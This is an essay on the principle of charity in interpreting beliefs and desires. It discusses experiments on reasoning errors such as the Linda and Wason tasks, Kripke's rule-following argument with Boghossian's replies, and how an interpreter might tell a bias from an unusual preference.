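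Davidson's defenders reply that charity requires agreement mainly about everyday matters, such as whether the cat is on the mat, and leaves room for deep disagreement about ethics. Dresner adds a reply from Robert Wachbroit that amounts to the principle of humanity, since it requires only that other people see the world roughly as we would in their position, rather than as we do.

This leaves open how much of a person's outlook an interpreter should imagine sharing. Suppose the woman who refused the bridge ticket belongs to a church that condemns gambling, and her interpreter grew up among people who bet on everything. If he imagines having only her evidence, he will think a scruple about gambling unlikely and conclude that she doubts the bridge. If he also imagines having her upbringing, he will think the scruple quite likely. If he imagines having all her values too, he will get her right,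 but only because he already knows what he was trying to find out. Humanity is useful between these extremes, but neither Grandy's principle nor Lewis's specifies exactly how much the interpreter should imagine sharing.

The interpreter's own values do less harm if he treats them as a guide that evidence can correct. If a woman refuses a bet, he can offer her the opposite one, and if she refuses that too, it becomes much more probable that she has a scruple against betting. But if he had given that scruple a prior of zero because he found it unintelligible, no evidence could change his mind, since Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and zero stays zero. Lewis called his limits on intelligible desires presumptive, so an interpreter who follows him should give even a craving for a saucer of mud some small probability.

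### What evidence could favour one prior

Karla's choices cannot show which interpreter began with the better prior, because they are equally likely on both interpretations. Our intuitions about cases like Paul's are not independent evidence either, if the principle we are testing is supposed to justify them. Dresner attributes this worry to the philosopher Peter Pagin, who thinks we should treat charity as an empirical generalisation from ordinary facts about what people mean.

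Evidence about other people can help an interpreter choose a prior. The interpreter could question at length, about the bridge, a hundred of Karla's neighbours who have read the same report. If seventy exaggerate the risk, that is a good reason to start with a prior of 0.7 that Karla does too, just as a doctor starts from how common a disease is. We can also compare how well interpreters predict what strangers will say after a few minutes' acquaintance. If those who expect familiar mistakes do better than those who expect truth, they have the better priors, at least about the kinds of belief that show in what people say.

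But to learn what the neighbours think, the interpreter has to interpret them, and she will assume that by "collapse" they mean collapse and that they mostly say what they believe. She can therefore use a survey to find out whether people exaggerate risks, but not whether the brain in the vat has beliefs about voltages, or whether everyone who gives to charity secretly hopes for poisonings that nobody will ever discover, because the survey's answers would be the same either way. To rule out interpretations like these, she has to argue that they don't fit what we mean by belief and desire, as Lewis does, or that some fact besides behaviour counts against them, as realists do.

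## Do experiments on reasoning errors count against charity?

Since the 1960s psychologists have run experiments in which most people seem to break elementary rules of logic and probability. If they do, an interpreter who expects people to be coherent, as Davidson recommends, will often be wrong about them. But the experimenters have to interpret their participants too. A participant may give a strange answer because they reasoned badly or because they understood the question in an unexpected way, just as Kurt's remark about the weather could come from a false belief or an unfamiliar meaning.

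### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy. They think people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a typical case, and Linda's description fits a typical feminist much better than a typical bank teller.

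A charitable interpreter could say that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, just as "tea" means tea without milk when a waiter offers "tea, or tea with milk". Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the question to rule out misunderstandings.

| Version | Participants | Favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | 142 students | 85% |
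| Rate the probability of each on a scale | 119 students | 82% |
| The same, with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 students | 57% |
| Which would you bet on to win $10? | 60 students | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each on a scale | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics | 36% |

The bet is hard to explain by an unusual sense of "probable", since the question did not contain the word. A student could still have taken "bank teller" to mean a teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman checked for this kind of misreading with a question about the tennis champion Björn Borg. Of 93 people, 72 per cent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. The researchers then showed 56 other people possible set-by-set results and asked which fitted each statement. Nearly all said that a match Borg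 lost after losing the first set fitted the statement that he would lose the first set, so they understood it in the ordinary way.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued that the error largely goes away when the question is about numbers of people. Tversky and Kahneman had already found something similar. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked 117 others how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent did so. Gigerenzer and Hertwig can say that the new question was clearer, while Tversky and Kahneman think it helped students see that one group includes the other. A further result favours the second explanation. When Tversky and Kahneman kept the original questions but first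 asked what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell from 65 to 31 per cent. The extra question may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but it seems more likely to have helped people think.

Hertwig and Kahneman later agreed on a joint test, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig suspected that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as covering both groups, as in "I invited friends and colleagues". In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) report that asking about numbers of people did not remove the error under any wording. The error disappeared under some wordings when they also dropped the unrelated statements that had filled out the list. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated this study with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According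 to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, they found the effect for Linda, with no sign that an ambiguous "and" explained it, but not for a second character, James. The Linda result therefore holds up, but it doesn't extend to every description of this kind.

### Wason's cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a test of how people reason with "if". In one version, which Stich describes, a mask covers the left or right half of each of four cards. Participants have to say which hidden halves they must see to find out whether every one of these cards with a circle on the left also has a circle on the right. Only a card with a circle on the left and none on the right would break the rule, so they need to uncover the card that shows a circle on the left and the card that shows no circle on the right. Five of 128 university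 students chose these two. The most common wrong answers were to choose both cards that show circles, or just the card that shows a circle on the left.

People do much better with some rules that have the same logical form. Stich reports this result for a rule about stamps, and the magazine Nautilus reports it for a rule about drinkers. The second result comes from a 1982 experiment in which Richard Griggs and James Cox asked participants to imagine being police officers in a bar.

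| Rule | What could reveal a violation | What could not | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there is a circle on the left, there is one on the right | a circle on the left; no circle on the right | no circle on the left; a circle on the right | 5 of 128 |
| If an envelope is sealed, it has a 5d stamp | a sealed envelope; a cheaper stamp | an open envelope; a 5d stamp | 22 of 24 |
| If someone is drinking beer, that person must be over 21 | a beer drinker; someone under 21 | someone with a soft drink; someone over 21 | 75% |

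Griggs and Cox also found that stamps did not help students in Florida, who had never lived under such a postal rule. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argued that what matters is whether people are looking for cheats, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it, rather than whether the rule is familiar. She thinks natural selection has equipped people to spot cheats. Most of her participants did well with an invented rule from an imaginary tribe, that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. She then reversed the rule to say that a man with a tattoo eats cassava root. The logically correct choice was now to check the tattooed men and the men eating something else, but most participants still checked the cassava eaters and the men without tattoos. So they seem to have succeeded with the original rule by looking for cheats rather than by understanding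 "if".

*Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task* (1993) confirmed in experiments with 760 people that such social rules improve performance. Psychologists disagree about why. *A cheater-detection module?* points out that people generally solve the task when a rule states what someone must do but fail when it describes how things are. Dan Sperber and others argued that a rule's content affects what people take it to imply, and so what seems worth checking, while Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) defended specialised systems for social contracts and for hazards. In 2018 Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird reviewed 228 experiments with the task. People tended to choose cards that fitted the rule, cards that might break it, or both, and certain contents and instructions made them more likely to look for violations.

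Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that the usual wrong answer is a sensible answer to a different question. Suppose we want to know whether a mushroom makes people ill. We would do well to ask people who ate it whether they are ill, and to ask ill people what they ate. Asking healthy people what they ate is mostly a waste of time, because hardly any of them will have eaten the mushroom. Students who choose both cards with circles may likewise be treating the rule as a claim about the world at large rather than about four cards.

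One of Stich's examples is hard to fit into this account. Some participants had asked for only the card with a circle on the left. They then uncovered both that card and the one with no circle on the right, found a circle under each mask, and agreed that the second card broke the rule. Many of them still insisted that they had needed to see only the first. It is difficult to think of a way of understanding the task that would make this reasonable.

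### Two descriptions of one choice

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. They described the same outcomes to one group as lives saved and to another as deaths.

| Group | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | 200 people will be saved | a one-third chance that 600 will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that no one will | 72% |
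| 155 students | 400 people will die | a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 will | 22% |

If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other description, since 72 − 22 = 50. This framing effect is a serious problem for an interpreter who wants to infer utilities from choices, because the students seem cautious under one description and willing to gamble under the other. Kahneman's *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* explains such effects by how easily different thoughts come to mind.

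But each certain option describes what happens to only some of the people. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and may likewise take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On that reading the first option is better than the second, and it makes sense to choose differently in the two versions. David Mandel reported in 2014 that most people did read the numbers this way, and that the framing effect vanished when he wrote "exactly 200". In 2016 Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin also removed the ambiguity but still found the effect. The Many Labs replication, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2014, used the original description with more than 6,000 people and found an effect about half as large as in 1981. We can be confident that the wording affects choices, but not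 that everyone it affects is irrational.

### Davidson's own experiments

Davidson did experiments on choice before he wrote about interpretation. *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* (1957), written with the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel, describes their attempt to measure students' utilities for small sums of money by Ramsey's method. They first needed an event that the students thought exactly as likely as not. Many people favour one side of an ordinary coin or die, so they made a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Most of the students then chose among bets consistently enough for the researchers to estimate their utilities.

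In "Hempel on Explaining Action" (1976), Davidson recalled a later experiment that was harder to interpret. People chose between every pair of options in a small set, and repeated this in several more sessions. At first many of their preferences were circular, with someone preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These circles gradually disappeared, although nobody rewarded the participants or commented on their answers. Perhaps they had consistent preferences all along and became better at expressing them, or perhaps they formed those preferences by choosing. Davidson could not find a theory to explain the change, and wrote that he gave up experimental psychology.

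Davidson concluded in "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974) that experiments cannot test whether people are rational without assumptions about how to interpret their choices. If someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, she may have changed her mind between choices or seen the options differently from the experimenter. Davidson compared consistency to the rule that if one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If our measurements violated this rule, we would suspect the ruler or suppose that a stick had shrunk, because without the rule we would not be measuring length at all.

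Davidson's comparison with measuring length works well for occasional inconsistencies. But if careful measurements kept showing that one object was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would eventually stop saying that those objects had lengths. Framing effects are regular in this way, so Davidson may have to say that some people have no definite preference between the two disease programmes. That seems acceptable for a choice they had never considered, but it would be harder to accept if their choices between familiar things also depended on the wording.

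### Can experiments show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argues in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981, reprinted 2012) that no experiment could show people to be irrational. In his view, rules of reasoning get their authority from people's intuitive judgements about particular inferences. We build the rules from those judgements, and the correct rules are the simplest set that agrees with most of them. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason has to use the same judgements in the same way, and so will end up with the same rules. That ability, or competence, therefore cannot be faulty. Cohen attributes the mistakes people do make to things like inattention and poor memory.

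Stich objects that people probably differ in how they reason, as they do in dialect. Their judgements would then support several sets of rules, and Cohen has no good way to choose between them. If each person's own rules are right for her, a stupid inference is acceptable as long as it follows those rules. If the majority's rules are right, most people cannot reason badly. But most people seem to reason badly when they predict that someone with an exceptional test result will do equally well next time. Exceptional results are usually partly luck, so the next one tends to be closer to average. Stich would instead rely on the judgements of experts in the relevant kind of reasoning.

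In a 1980 paper with the psychologist Richard Nisbett, he had also argued that people can reflect on a bad rule and still endorse it, such as the rule that red is due after a run of black at roulette. Tversky and Kahneman's results give this some support. They showed 58 students two arguments about Linda, one based on the fact that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers and the other on her resemblance to a feminist, and 65 per cent found the second more convincing. Yet in a similar test about rolls of a die, 76 per cent of 88 students chose the valid argument. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted 24 physicians with conjunction errors in their own diagnoses, none defended the errors, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

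Cohen could say that this is what he means by considered judgement, and that people do accept the right rule once someone explains it. But then his argument shows only that people would reason well after instruction, whereas an interpreter needs to know what they believe now.

Dennett defends charity differently. He had argued in 1978 that a set of irrational beliefs admits no coherent description, because we ascribe beliefs by assuming rationality. Stich answers that we can easily describe the students who defended the wrong cards as understanding the problem and believing they needed to see those cards. Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981) with one of Stich's other examples, a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass and gives a customer 11 cents change from 25 instead of 13. Dennett doubts that we can say exactly what the boy believes. If he believes that 25 minus 12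 is 11, he should say so when asked, and if he believes that he handed over 13 cents, he must have miscounted the coins. Probably neither is quite true. Dennett thinks we should explain the mistake by how the boy's arithmetic went wrong, which means leaving the intentional stance.

This is plausible for a momentary slip. It is much less plausible for the card problem, because people who defend an answer at length show what they believe. Answers to the Linda problem may be of both kinds. One student who accepted the rule afterwards said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion", so it is unclear what the student had believed about Linda's job.

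Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five strengths of charity. The weakest only forbids assuming in advance that people are irrational, and the strongest forbids ever calling them irrational. They defend the middle one, which allows us to call someone irrational only if we have evidence for an account of what she is doing instead. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of the Linda problem is an account of this kind. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, similarly treats charity as a way to construct a provisional first translation.

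Thagard and Nisbett also warn that strong charity can make us think worse of people. If we assume that others reason perfectly, we will tend to blame the harm they do on selfish or malicious desires. Suppose a man votes to close a clinic that his neighbours need. He may have misread the figures on how many people use it, or he may not care about his neighbours. An interpreter who rules out mistakes in reasoning has to reject the first explanation, and so is more likely to accept the second.

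The experiments count against strong charity, because some participants persisted in their mistakes after the obvious misunderstandings had been ruled out. They do not count against Thagard and Nisbett's version, and the experimenters needed charity themselves. To conclude that a student had misjudged Linda, Tversky and Kahneman had to assume that the student knew what a bank teller was and wanted to answer correctly. They advise psychologists to apply "interpretive charity", and call an answer a fallacy only if most people who give it would accept, after an explanation, that they had made a real mistake and not just misread the words.

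### How much of the dispute is real

Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that much of the disagreement between evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides, and researchers who follow Tversky and Kahneman is rhetorical. The main claims of Tversky and Kahneman's followers are that people regularly break the rules of probability on many problems, and often do so because they rely on rules of thumb. Some have also suggested that people have nothing better than faulty rules of thumb, but Samuels and colleagues think the evidence does not support this. The evolutionary psychologists' main claim is that the mind has many specialised mechanisms, which should work best with information in the form that our ancestors encountered. They exaggerate when they say that the errors simply "disappear".

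A question about a medical test shows how the main claims fit together. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones and one sick one will test positive, so the chance is about 2 per cent. Samuels and colleagues report that only 18 per cent of a group of staff and students at Harvard Medical School gave an answer close to this, while 45 per cent answered "95 per cent". In 1996 Cosmides and her colleague John Tooby restated the problem in numbers of people, and 76 per cent got it right. This improvement means that people have better methods than their answers to the first version suggested, and that the first version led most of them astray.

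If Samuels and colleagues are right, an interpreter should expect people to reason well in some settings and make predictable mistakes in others, which is close to Grandy's principle of humanity. But this expectation does not settle what counts as a mistake. *Rationality wars* contrasts Kahneman's standard, which comes from logic and probability theory, with Gigerenzer's, which is based on how well a way of thinking suits a person's environment. By Gigerenzer's standard, a rule of thumb that usually works may be rational even though it sometimes gives inconsistent answers.

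### Mistakes as economical thinking

Resource-rational models take account of the cost of thinking. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the approach in "Resource-Rational Analysis" (2020). A person with limited time and mental capacity should use the method of thinking that maximises

expected utility of the resulting act − cost of the thinking.

Suppose checking a bill takes a shopkeeper 3 units of effort and cuts the chance of an error from 10 to 1 per cent. If an error would do 20 units of harm, checking prevents 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 units on average, so it is not worth the effort. If an error would do 100 units of harm, checking prevents 9, and she should check. The model therefore predicts fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Lieder and his colleagues found a similar pattern in people who estimated a quantity by starting from a given number and adjusting it. They adjusted less when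 time was costly and more when errors were costly.

Related models assume that people judge probabilities by calling a few cases to mind. Suppose 10 per cent of women like Linda are bank tellers and 8 per cent are feminist bank tellers. Someone who imagines ten women to estimate the first figure, and ten others to estimate the second, will find more feminist bank tellers in the second group than bank tellers in the first about 28 per cent of the time. That could explain an error rate of 25 per cent but not 85 per cent, because chance variation in samples of equal size will favour the less likely statement less than half the time. Such a model therefore needs a further reason why feminist bank tellers come to mind so easily, and Tversky and Kahneman's account supplies one.

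Tversky and Kahneman's own evidence on whether stakes matter is inconclusive. They offered students $25 if a chosen sequence of red and green appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear unless the first did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, as did 62 per cent of those with an imaginary prize. Real money did not reduce the error, which seems to count against the idea that the students were saving effort. But the shorter sequence wins about 12 per cent of the time and the longer one about 8 per cent, so the mistake cost them only about a dollar on average. A student could reasonably have decided that the problem wasn't worth much thought.

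An interpreter has to work out how burdensome a person finds thinking, as well as the person's credences and utilities. Thagard and Nisbett had already complained that economists can explain away almost any departure from expected utility theory by assuming some suitable limitation. If the interpreter could assume any burden she liked, she could likewise excuse every mistake by supposing that thinking was burdensome enough. To avoid this she needs separate evidence of the burden, such as how long people take over a problem, or whether they still make the mistake when it would cost them a month's pay.

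## Can a mistake be told from an unusual intention?

Linguists need separate evidence of this kind too, because what people say is an unreliable guide to the language they know. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguishes a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of her language, from her performance, which is her use of it on particular occasions. Ordinary talk contains false starts, broken rules and sentences that change course halfway, which Chomsky attributes to limited memory, distraction and shifts of attention. The linguist has to work out from this material which rules the speaker has mastered. An interpreter who wants to separate people's desires from their mistakes in pursuing them has a similar task, and might borrow the linguist's methods.

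### How linguists recognise a slip

"The bridge that the man who the mayor hired designed is late" seems impossible to understand at first, but an English speaker with a pencil can work out that the mayor hired a man, the man designed a bridge and the bridge is late. Chomsky would call the sentence grammatical but not very acceptable, because people can't understand it at once. He argues that no rule of grammar could exclude such sentences, because each rule that produces them also produces acceptable ones. Limiting how often a speaker may apply one rule would not help, since several different rules can make a sentence just as hard to understand when each applies only once.

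A limit on memory explains the difficulty better. A listener can follow "The mayor hired the man who designed the bridge that opened late", and could still follow it if more clauses were added to the end. In the nested sentence, she has to remember each unfinished clause until the clauses inside it end. So Chomsky can use a limit we already have reason to believe in to predict which sentences people will have trouble with.

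Chomsky also relies on the speaker's judgement, which he calls the ultimate standard for any grammar. But her first reaction may be wrong, and the linguist may have to draw her judgement out. Few people notice that "I had a book stolen" has at least three meanings. Someone may have taken my book, I may have hired a thief to take one, or I may have nearly got away with stealing one. Chomsky brings out each meaning by adding a few words, as in "I had a book stolen from my car". He says this teaches the hearer nothing new about her language and only makes her knowledge evident to her.

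### A shopper who always takes the middle one

We can try to sort choices in the same way, treating a person's underlying desires as her competence and her biases as errors of performance. Consider a shopper who always buys the middle-priced kettle. Suppose we know what each kettle is worth to her from what she would pay for it if it were the only one on sale.

| Price of kettle | What it is worth to her | Gain from buying it |
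|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 35 | 55 | 20 |
| 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 90 | 85 | −5 |

When the shop stocks the three cheapest kettles, she buys the one for 35. When it stocks the three dearest, she buys the one for 60. If she cares only about kettles and money, she throws away 10 each time, because the cheapest kettle on the shelf would have been the better buy. On this interpretation, the range of prices distorts her choice. But she may dislike looking either mean or showy, so that taking the middle item is itself worth 15 to her. In that case she has chosen well both times. On either interpretation, she buys the item with the highest score, where

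score = worth − price + 15 if it is the middle item.

The two interpretations predict the same purchases and disagree only about whether the 15 measures something she wants or the size of her mistake.

Tiredness is a less reliable sign of a mistake here than in grammar. People think a tired or tipsy person may reveal what she really wants because she has stopped holding it back, but nobody thinks a tired speaker reveals her true grammar. If the shopper takes the middle kettle mainly when she is tired, tiredness may be biasing her choice, or it may be weakening the thrift that usually keeps her from taking the one she wants.

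Her own verdict is better evidence. If we show her the table and she says "How silly of me", that suggests the bias. If she says "I know, but I like the middle one", that suggests the preference. Still, her verdict has less authority than a speaker's judgement about grammar. If all English speakers accept a sentence after careful reflection, it is hard to see how they could be wrong about English, but a person can reflect carefully on what she wants and still be wrong.

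An interpreter who uses these signs assumes that some of the shopper's behaviour, such as what she says when rested and well informed, shows what she wants, and that other behaviour shows her mistakes. An argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke casts doubt on any such division.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) takes the argument from Wittgenstein's later work, though Kripke offers it as the argument that struck him and not as a faithful account of Wittgenstein. A woman has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and Kripke picks a small one for convenience.) Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because what she always meant by "plus" was quus, where

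x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic says she should answer 5 if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that Kripke grants the suggestion is "absolutely wild". But it is logically possible, so if it is false, some fact about her must make it false.

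Kripke lets her search for this fact with perfect memory and complete knowledge of her past behaviour and states of mind, so if she can't find it, missing information isn't the reason. The sceptic asks about the past only because the two of them need words with settled meanings to hold the conversation. If nothing made it true that she meant plus yesterday, nothing makes it true today either. Verheggen stresses in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions.

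The sceptic can also reinterpret any general rule the woman may have learned. Suppose she learned to add two numbers by counting out a heap for each, pushing the heaps together and counting the result. He can give "count" an odd meaning, on which anyone who counts a heap made by combining two others must answer 5 if one of them had 57 or more items. Any rule she cites to explain "count" will contain further words, and he can reinterpret those too. A special feeling that accompanies adding won't help, because it doesn't determine the right answer to a new sum. Kripke also considers the suggestion that meaning plus is a primitive state that can't be explained in other terms. He finds this "completely mysterious", since a finite state in a finite mind would have to settle the answers to infinitely many sums.

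The argument extends to desires, because wanting something makes some outcomes satisfying, just as meaning plus makes some answers right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man who wants to smoke a Bolivar Number 3 will get what he wants from that kind of cigar and not from another. So the sceptic can ask what made it true that the shopper wanted good value, rather than good value only in ranges where the good-value item is the middle-priced one.

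### Dispositions and ideal conditions

The most popular answer is that the woman meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. Before anyone asked, it was already true that she would say 125. Kripke replies that her dispositions are finite too, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for numbers too long for her to take in.

A speaker's dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose a man regularly forgets to carry, so that he gives 115 for 68 + 57. If his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", he means a function that gives 115 for these numbers, and he has made no mistake. Kripke concludes that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact to determine meaning. If the man means plus, he should answer 125, but it does not follow that he will.

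The natural repair is to consider only what people would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention. Kripke asks how anyone could know what a person would say if her brain were "stuffed with extra brain matter". If we stipulate that she would still answer as she intended, we assume that she intended one function and not the other. We could instead consider what people say after being corrected, but Kripke observes that some people never learn, and that suggestible people may give up right answers for wrong ones. If we count only corrections towards the right answer, we again assume what we set out to explain.

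Kripke notes in a footnote that the same problem affects linguistics. The notion of competence depends on the notion of following a rule, because a speaker's competence is the rules that she has mastered. If, as he thinks Wittgenstein's argument implies, claims about which rule someone follows neither state facts nor explain behaviour, then the use of competence in linguistics "needs serious reconsideration". Chomsky treats dispositions only as evidence of a mental reality behind behaviour, and does not define competence by them. But looking for the rule in the machinery of the mind doesn't help unless we can say when that machinery is working properly. Dennett's adding device, which might have been making mistakes or dropping the hundreds on purpose, shows how hard this can be.

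In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) finds the point about finite dispositions weak. Physicists can know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure without knowing everything else that would be true if gases were ideal. Similarly, we may know that a person would call the horses on Alpha Centauri "horses" if she survived the journey. Not every idealisation is legitimate, since a tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because a much bigger and faster tortoise would. But Boghossian thinks it is up to Kripke to show that an idealised adder is like the bigger, faster tortoise.

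He finds mistakes a much harder problem. On a dark night, a man may call a cow a horse. To say that his word "horse" still means horse, a dispositional theory has to describe conditions in which he would apply it only to horses. The description can't mention what he means or believes, because the theory is supposed to explain those facts.

Boghossian argues that nobody can specify the ideal conditions without mentioning beliefs, because what we conclude from what we see depends on our other beliefs. His example is Neil, who sees a currawong, another black and white bird, and takes it for a magpie. Neil may think that magpies look like this, that only magpies live nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. Better light and more time would not correct any of these errors. The ideal conditions would have to exclude every belief that could mislead him, and the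 list of such beliefs is endless. To exclude them, we would first have to say, without mentioning beliefs, what makes a state of Neil's the belief that only magpies live nearby, and if we could do that, we would not need the dispositional theory.

This is a strong objection to defining what people mean or want by what they would do under ideal conditions, but a weaker one to using good conditions as evidence. We can describe an hour's rest, a pencil or a list of prices without saying anything about what the shopper wants, and we can observe how her choices change. But these observations don't justify assuming that the changes bring her closer to her real desires. If a rested shopper switches to the cheapest kettle because she now remembers her mother's lectures on thrift, the change may have taken her further from them.

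Psychologists who study reasoning depend on the same distinction. Cohen counted all errors in reasoning as errors of performance. Edward Stein, in *Without Good Reason* (1996), concludes that whether people are rational is an empirical question, to be answered with all the resources of a developed cognitive science. Stein seems right and Cohen wrong, because Cohen's argument would settle the question without evidence. But Kripke's problem affects how we interpret the evidence. If a man never carries digits when given sums, his answers alone cannot show whether he is adding badly or correctly following a different rule.

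### Does the simpler function win?

Lewis again replies to the sceptic that addition is the more natural function. Kripke considers the similar suggestion that addition is the simpler hypothesis. He answers that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for them to describe. This does not refute Lewis, because he thinks naturalness is part of what makes it true that she meant plus, not evidence for some further fact. Anyone who accepts that some properties are more natural than others can therefore deny that she meant quus.

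The man who forgets to carry could be following the rule "add each column and ignore what you would carry", which has no arbitrary break at 57 and fits his answers exactly. Addition is probably more natural, but to take him as adding we must count many of his answers as mistakes. Lewis did not say how many mistakes a gain in naturalness is worth. Here we can ask the man to count out 68 beans and 57 beans and then count them all together. If he is puzzled to find 125, he was trying to add.

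J. D. Kenyon, who reviewed Stein's book, hopes that simplicity will support the view that humans are generally rational. Kenyon's reasoning is that norms of good reasoning are simpler than patterns of systematic error, so the simplest explanation of what people do should treat them as generally rational. Kenyon also thinks Stein may be too quick to read systematic errors as a sign that people are built to be irrational, when they may only be prone to err in particular contexts. Appealing to simplicity is reasonable in the Linda problem, where the alternative to a short rule of probability is a long list of tendencies. It doesn't help with the shopper, because "She wants good value, but the middle price attracts her" is no simpler than "She likes good value and the middle price". Neither desire is unnatural in Lewis's sense, either. Wright (2012) separates the question of which rule a person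 follows from the question of what that rule requires in a given case. We know what each desire would require of the shopper, but not which one she has.

### Does the community set the standard?

Kripke thinks that talk of meaning still has a use. On the solution he finds in Wittgenstein, we should stop asking which facts make it true that Jones means plus, and ask instead when people are entitled to say so. Smith may say that Jones means plus if Jones's answers agree often enough with those Smith is inclined to give. If we consider a person in isolation, we are never entitled to say that he answered wrongly. Kripke concludes that the difference between right and wrong answers requires a community.

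Boghossian objects that the requirement of agreement is unnecessary. If Smith were drunk or senile, it would be absurd for him to insist that Jones agree with him. We therefore have to say that Jones means plus if he agrees with Smith when Smith adds reliably, and then we may as well say that Jones means plus if he mostly gives the sum, a condition that mentions only Jones. Boghossian also argues that we cannot coherently deny that there are facts about meaning. If every claim about what a sentence means is false, no sentence means anything, yet a sentence must mean something to be false. Kripke tries to avoid this by saying that such claims are not meant to state facts. Boghossian replies that this position both requires truth to be a real property of sentences and implies that it is not.

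Crispin Wright once proposed that using a word correctly is using it as the community does. Boghossian points out that whole communities make the same mistakes. If a cow on a dark night can fool one man, it can fool 17,000 people like him, and on Wright's proposal "horse" would then mean "horse or cow". Wright later argued in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* (1984) that the community does no better than the lone speaker at providing objective meanings. We should expect this, since a community has also done only finitely many sums, and all of them may fit some version of quus.

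A community standard for desires would have an even odder result. If most customers took the middle kettle, that would be the correct choice, and nobody could have a bias that most people share. The students who changed their choice between disease programmes when the wording changed would have made no mistake, because so many others did the same. The community's practice cannot settle whether a particular shopper has a bias, though it may settle how people use the word.

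Boghossian concludes that there are facts about what people think and mean, and that we can't reduce them to facts of any other kind. He adds that the work of Quine, Davidson, Lewis and Grandy on interpretation does not need such a reduction, because its proper goal is to state the principles we already use successfully to understand others. That goal fits Grandy's work but not that of Lewis, who wanted the physical facts to determine what Karl believes. Boghossian admits that if the content of a belief is not a physical fact, it is hard to see how it can help to move someone's arm.

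### Testing the shopper

If Boghossian is right, there can be a fact about whether the shopper is biased, and we can look for evidence of it. A third possibility is that she believes the middle item is usually the best value.

| Test | She is biased | She likes taking the middle item | She thinks the middle item is the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that the shop sets its prices at random | still takes the middle one | still takes the middle one | stops |
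| We show her what she has lost by her own figures | regrets it | is unmoved | changes her mind about middle prices |
| She asks a friend to buy the next kettle for her | asks for the best value | asks for the middle one | asks for the middle one, unless she has learned better |

The most useful test is to have the shopper give a friend her instructions away from the shelf, where the range of prices cannot attract her. Similarly, in Chomsky's example, giving a speaker a pencil removes the strain on memory without changing their knowledge of English. Varying the situation also helps. If the shopper takes the middle item in company and the cheapest one when nobody is watching, a wish not to look mean explains the pattern. If her choice depends on whether the labels are red or blue, we will probably call it a bias, since she has no reason to care about a label's colour.

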